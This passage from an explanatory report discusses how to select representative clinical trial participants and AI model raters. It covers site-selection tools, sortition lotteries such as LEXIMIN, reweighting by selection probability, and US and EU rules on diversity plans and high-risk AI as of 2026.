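The researchers used data on 4,392 past trials from IQVIA, which runs trials and employs one of them. As an example, they picked one multiple sclerosis trial at random. FRAMM chose five of its 20 possible sites. Those five had enrolled 61 people, compared with 86 at the five sites that had enrolled the most. An earlier tool that considers only enrolment chose sites that had enrolled fewer people than FRAMM's. White people made up 56.1% of participants at the earlier tool's sites and 45.9% at FRAMM's. Capping white enrolment at the earlier tool's sites to match FRAMM's share would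 have cut total enrolment there by at least 18%.

One trial may not be typical. Across the test trials, FRAMM was not clearly better than the earlier tool on enrolment alone. Its chosen sites fell 51% short of the best possible total, compared with 53% for the earlier tool, a difference within the margin of error. FRAMM's main advantage is that users can accept lower enrolment in exchange for more diversity.

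The diversity figures also seem to rest on the assumption that the people who enrol at a site resemble its patients in general. One site in the multiple sclerosis trial enrolled 23 people, yet its racial breakdown includes a group with a share of 0.1%. One person in 23 would be 4.3%, so the breakdown probably describes the site's patients in general. The Siteman results suggest that the people who enrol often differ from a site's patients.

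Entropy is a questionable goal for most studies too, because it is highest when all groups are equally large, whatever the target population looks like. A better choice would be

F = −Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where qₖ is group k's share of the target population. This is 0 when the sample matches the target and negative otherwise. A developer choosing among several suppliers of raters could use the same objective.

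### Lotteries that even out people's chances

Quotas control the make-up of a sample but not each person's chance of being chosen. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public advise on policy, have worked on this problem in detail. They invite thousands of people at random, and those who volunteer form a pool. Some groups, such as graduates, tend to volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas and draw a panel from the pool that meets them.

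When groups volunteer at different rates, quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose organisers write to 700 people in group A and 300 in group B, and 90 and 10 volunteer, respectively. A panel of 20 that matches the population needs 14 people from A and 6 from B, so a volunteer from A has a 16% chance of selection and one from B has a 60% chance. Among everyone who received a letter, however, the average chance is 2% in both groups.

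Overlapping quotas on age, sex, education and region make the calculation much harder. Older software added one person at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that this left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. The paper's alternative, LEXIMIN, first makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on.

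The software starts with a few panels that satisfy the quotas and gives each a probability of being chosen, so that individuals' chances of selection are as equal as possible. It then adds whichever panel would most improve equality and recalculates, stopping when no new panel would help. A single random draw, using the final probabilities, picks the panel. The table shows four of the ten real assemblies the researchers tested it on.

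| Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, older software | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The calculation took between one second and 67 minutes on an ordinary computer, and the software is free.

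LEXIMIN spreads its probability over relatively few panels, so one person's chance of being chosen may depend heavily on whether another person is chosen. In an extreme case, two volunteers might only ever be chosen together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel passes. Actually repeating the draws would take far too long, but the paper's faster method worked on 78 of 86 real cases. In its basic form, this method makes individual chances less equal than LEXIMIN does.

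LEXIMIN is also open to manipulation. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that it raises low selection probabilities without regard for high ones, so someone who falsely claims a rare trait could greatly increase their chance of being selected. This matters for paid rater panels, whose members report their own traits and have a financial reason to lie.

A simpler lottery would suit many AI evaluations. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* discusses "adequacy-screening lotteries", in which people must meet a threshold and chance decides among those who do. A developer could set a pass mark for competence and draw raters at random from everyone who reaches it, instead of taking the highest scorers. The average score would fall a little, but people who narrowly passed would have the same chance of selection as the highest scorers. Applying assembly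 lotteries to raters is only a proposal, and no lottery can include people who never volunteered.

### Reweighting what remains

Analysts can correct some of the remaining skew by giving each participant a weight of one divided by their selection probability:

estimate = Σ(Yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

In the first two-group example, the sample had 560 people from group A (p = 0.8, average Y of 10) and 120 from group B (p = 0.4, average Y of 4). The weights are 1.25 and 2.5, so the groups count as 700 and 300 people. The estimate becomes

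(700 × 10 + 300 × 4) / 1,000 = 8.2

which is the true average, while the unweighted sample gave 8.94. Relative probabilities are enough, so analysts can estimate them from the log's counts.

The price is precision. If individual answers vary equally in both groups, a weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of size

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight. In the example, 680 people are worth about 615. If group B's selection probability were 0.05, it would supply only 15 people, each with a weight of 20, and the whole sample of 575 would be worth about 145.

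Reweighting requires that everyone in the target population have some chance of being selected, because no weight can make up for people who never appear in the sample. Random invitations help meet this condition. Drawing 10 people at random from a pool of 200 gives everyone in the pool at least a 5% chance of being invited, though people outside the pool still have none.

Second, the data must include everything that affects both selection and the answer. The earlier flagging example broke this condition because the test removed people for their opinions.

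### Cost, delay, privacy and the law on quotas

Staff can do these checks while recruitment continues, so they needn't delay the first invitation, though recruiters may object that they are too slow. At an assumed $60 an hour, reading 200 rejected files would cost about $10,000. Wójcik and colleagues cite an estimate that each day of delay in developing a drug costs about four times as much, $40,000. A small hospital may still find the check unaffordable, because the hospital pays for the readers while the drug company bears most of the cost of delay. The company should therefore fund the check.

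Privacy is a more serious objection, since counting groups requires sensitive data. Recent amendments to the EU AI Act make this easier. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that a new Article 4a allows such data to be used, as an exception, to detect and correct bias, under strict rules on necessity, pseudonymisation and deletion. A site can address much of the concern by storing demographic data separately from the screening software, giving access to one analyst, and keeping only the group totals once the check is done. Very small groups need extra care, because even a total can identify someone.

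Whether demographic quotas are legal depends on the country and on what people are being selected for. American drug regulators encourage trials to enrol a representative population. Paid rating work is closer to employment, where US law generally forbids choosing people by race. OpenAI gave legal reasons for not selecting InstructGPT's labellers by demographic traits, but Google recruited raters by identity for its study of toxic comments. A developer who can't use demographic quotas can still advertise more widely, set quotas for device or experience with chatbots, draw lots among qualified applicants, and reweight the results.

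### What the rules require in late 2026

A US law passed in December 2022 requires companies to submit diversity action plans for late-stage drug trials and some device trials, with enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The requirement is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalises its guidance, as House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2024) noted in a letter to the agency.

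The FDA took its draft off its website in January 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025). Decentrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells recruitment services, reports that the agency restored the draft the next month under a court order, then missed the June 2025 deadline for a final version. The final version was still not out in August 2026. Republicans in Congress now support enforcing the requirement, according to AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026), so it could still take effect.

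The FDA's final guidance *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends ways to enrol people who reflect the patients likely to take a drug, including those with other illnesses or disabilities. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that the guidance doesn't mandate diversity action plans or explain how the agency will tell real differences between groups from chance. In July 2026 the FDA also finalised three documents on broadening cancer trials. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* says they cover performance status, laboratory values and washout periods (the gaps required after earlier treatment). A company could follow all this advice and still not know which people its screening software misses.

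In Europe, software that selects raters is more likely to face specific rules than software that selects patients. The European Commission's *AI Act* page classes tools for employment and access to self-employment as high-risk, and gives CV-sorting software as an example. This category probably covers marketplaces that screen freelance raters. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name trial recruitment, so hospital software that selects patients may not count as high-risk unless it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The duties for employment tools were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027.

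Reporting standards leave a similar gap. Wójcik and colleagues note that the main guidelines for AI in medical research, including CONSORT-AI for trial reports and SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, apply when the AI itself is being studied. They don't cover software that only draws up the list of people to invite, so a trial can follow them without mentioning that software or how many people it rejected.

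None of these rules requires AI developers to publish how they chose the people who rated a model. FACET's public questionnaire shows that a company can disclose its training test and pass rates, but Chalkidis found that the documents for leading models give few such details. A useful account would state the target population, the number of people at each step, the pass mark, and what the developer found when it checked some of the people it had rejected.
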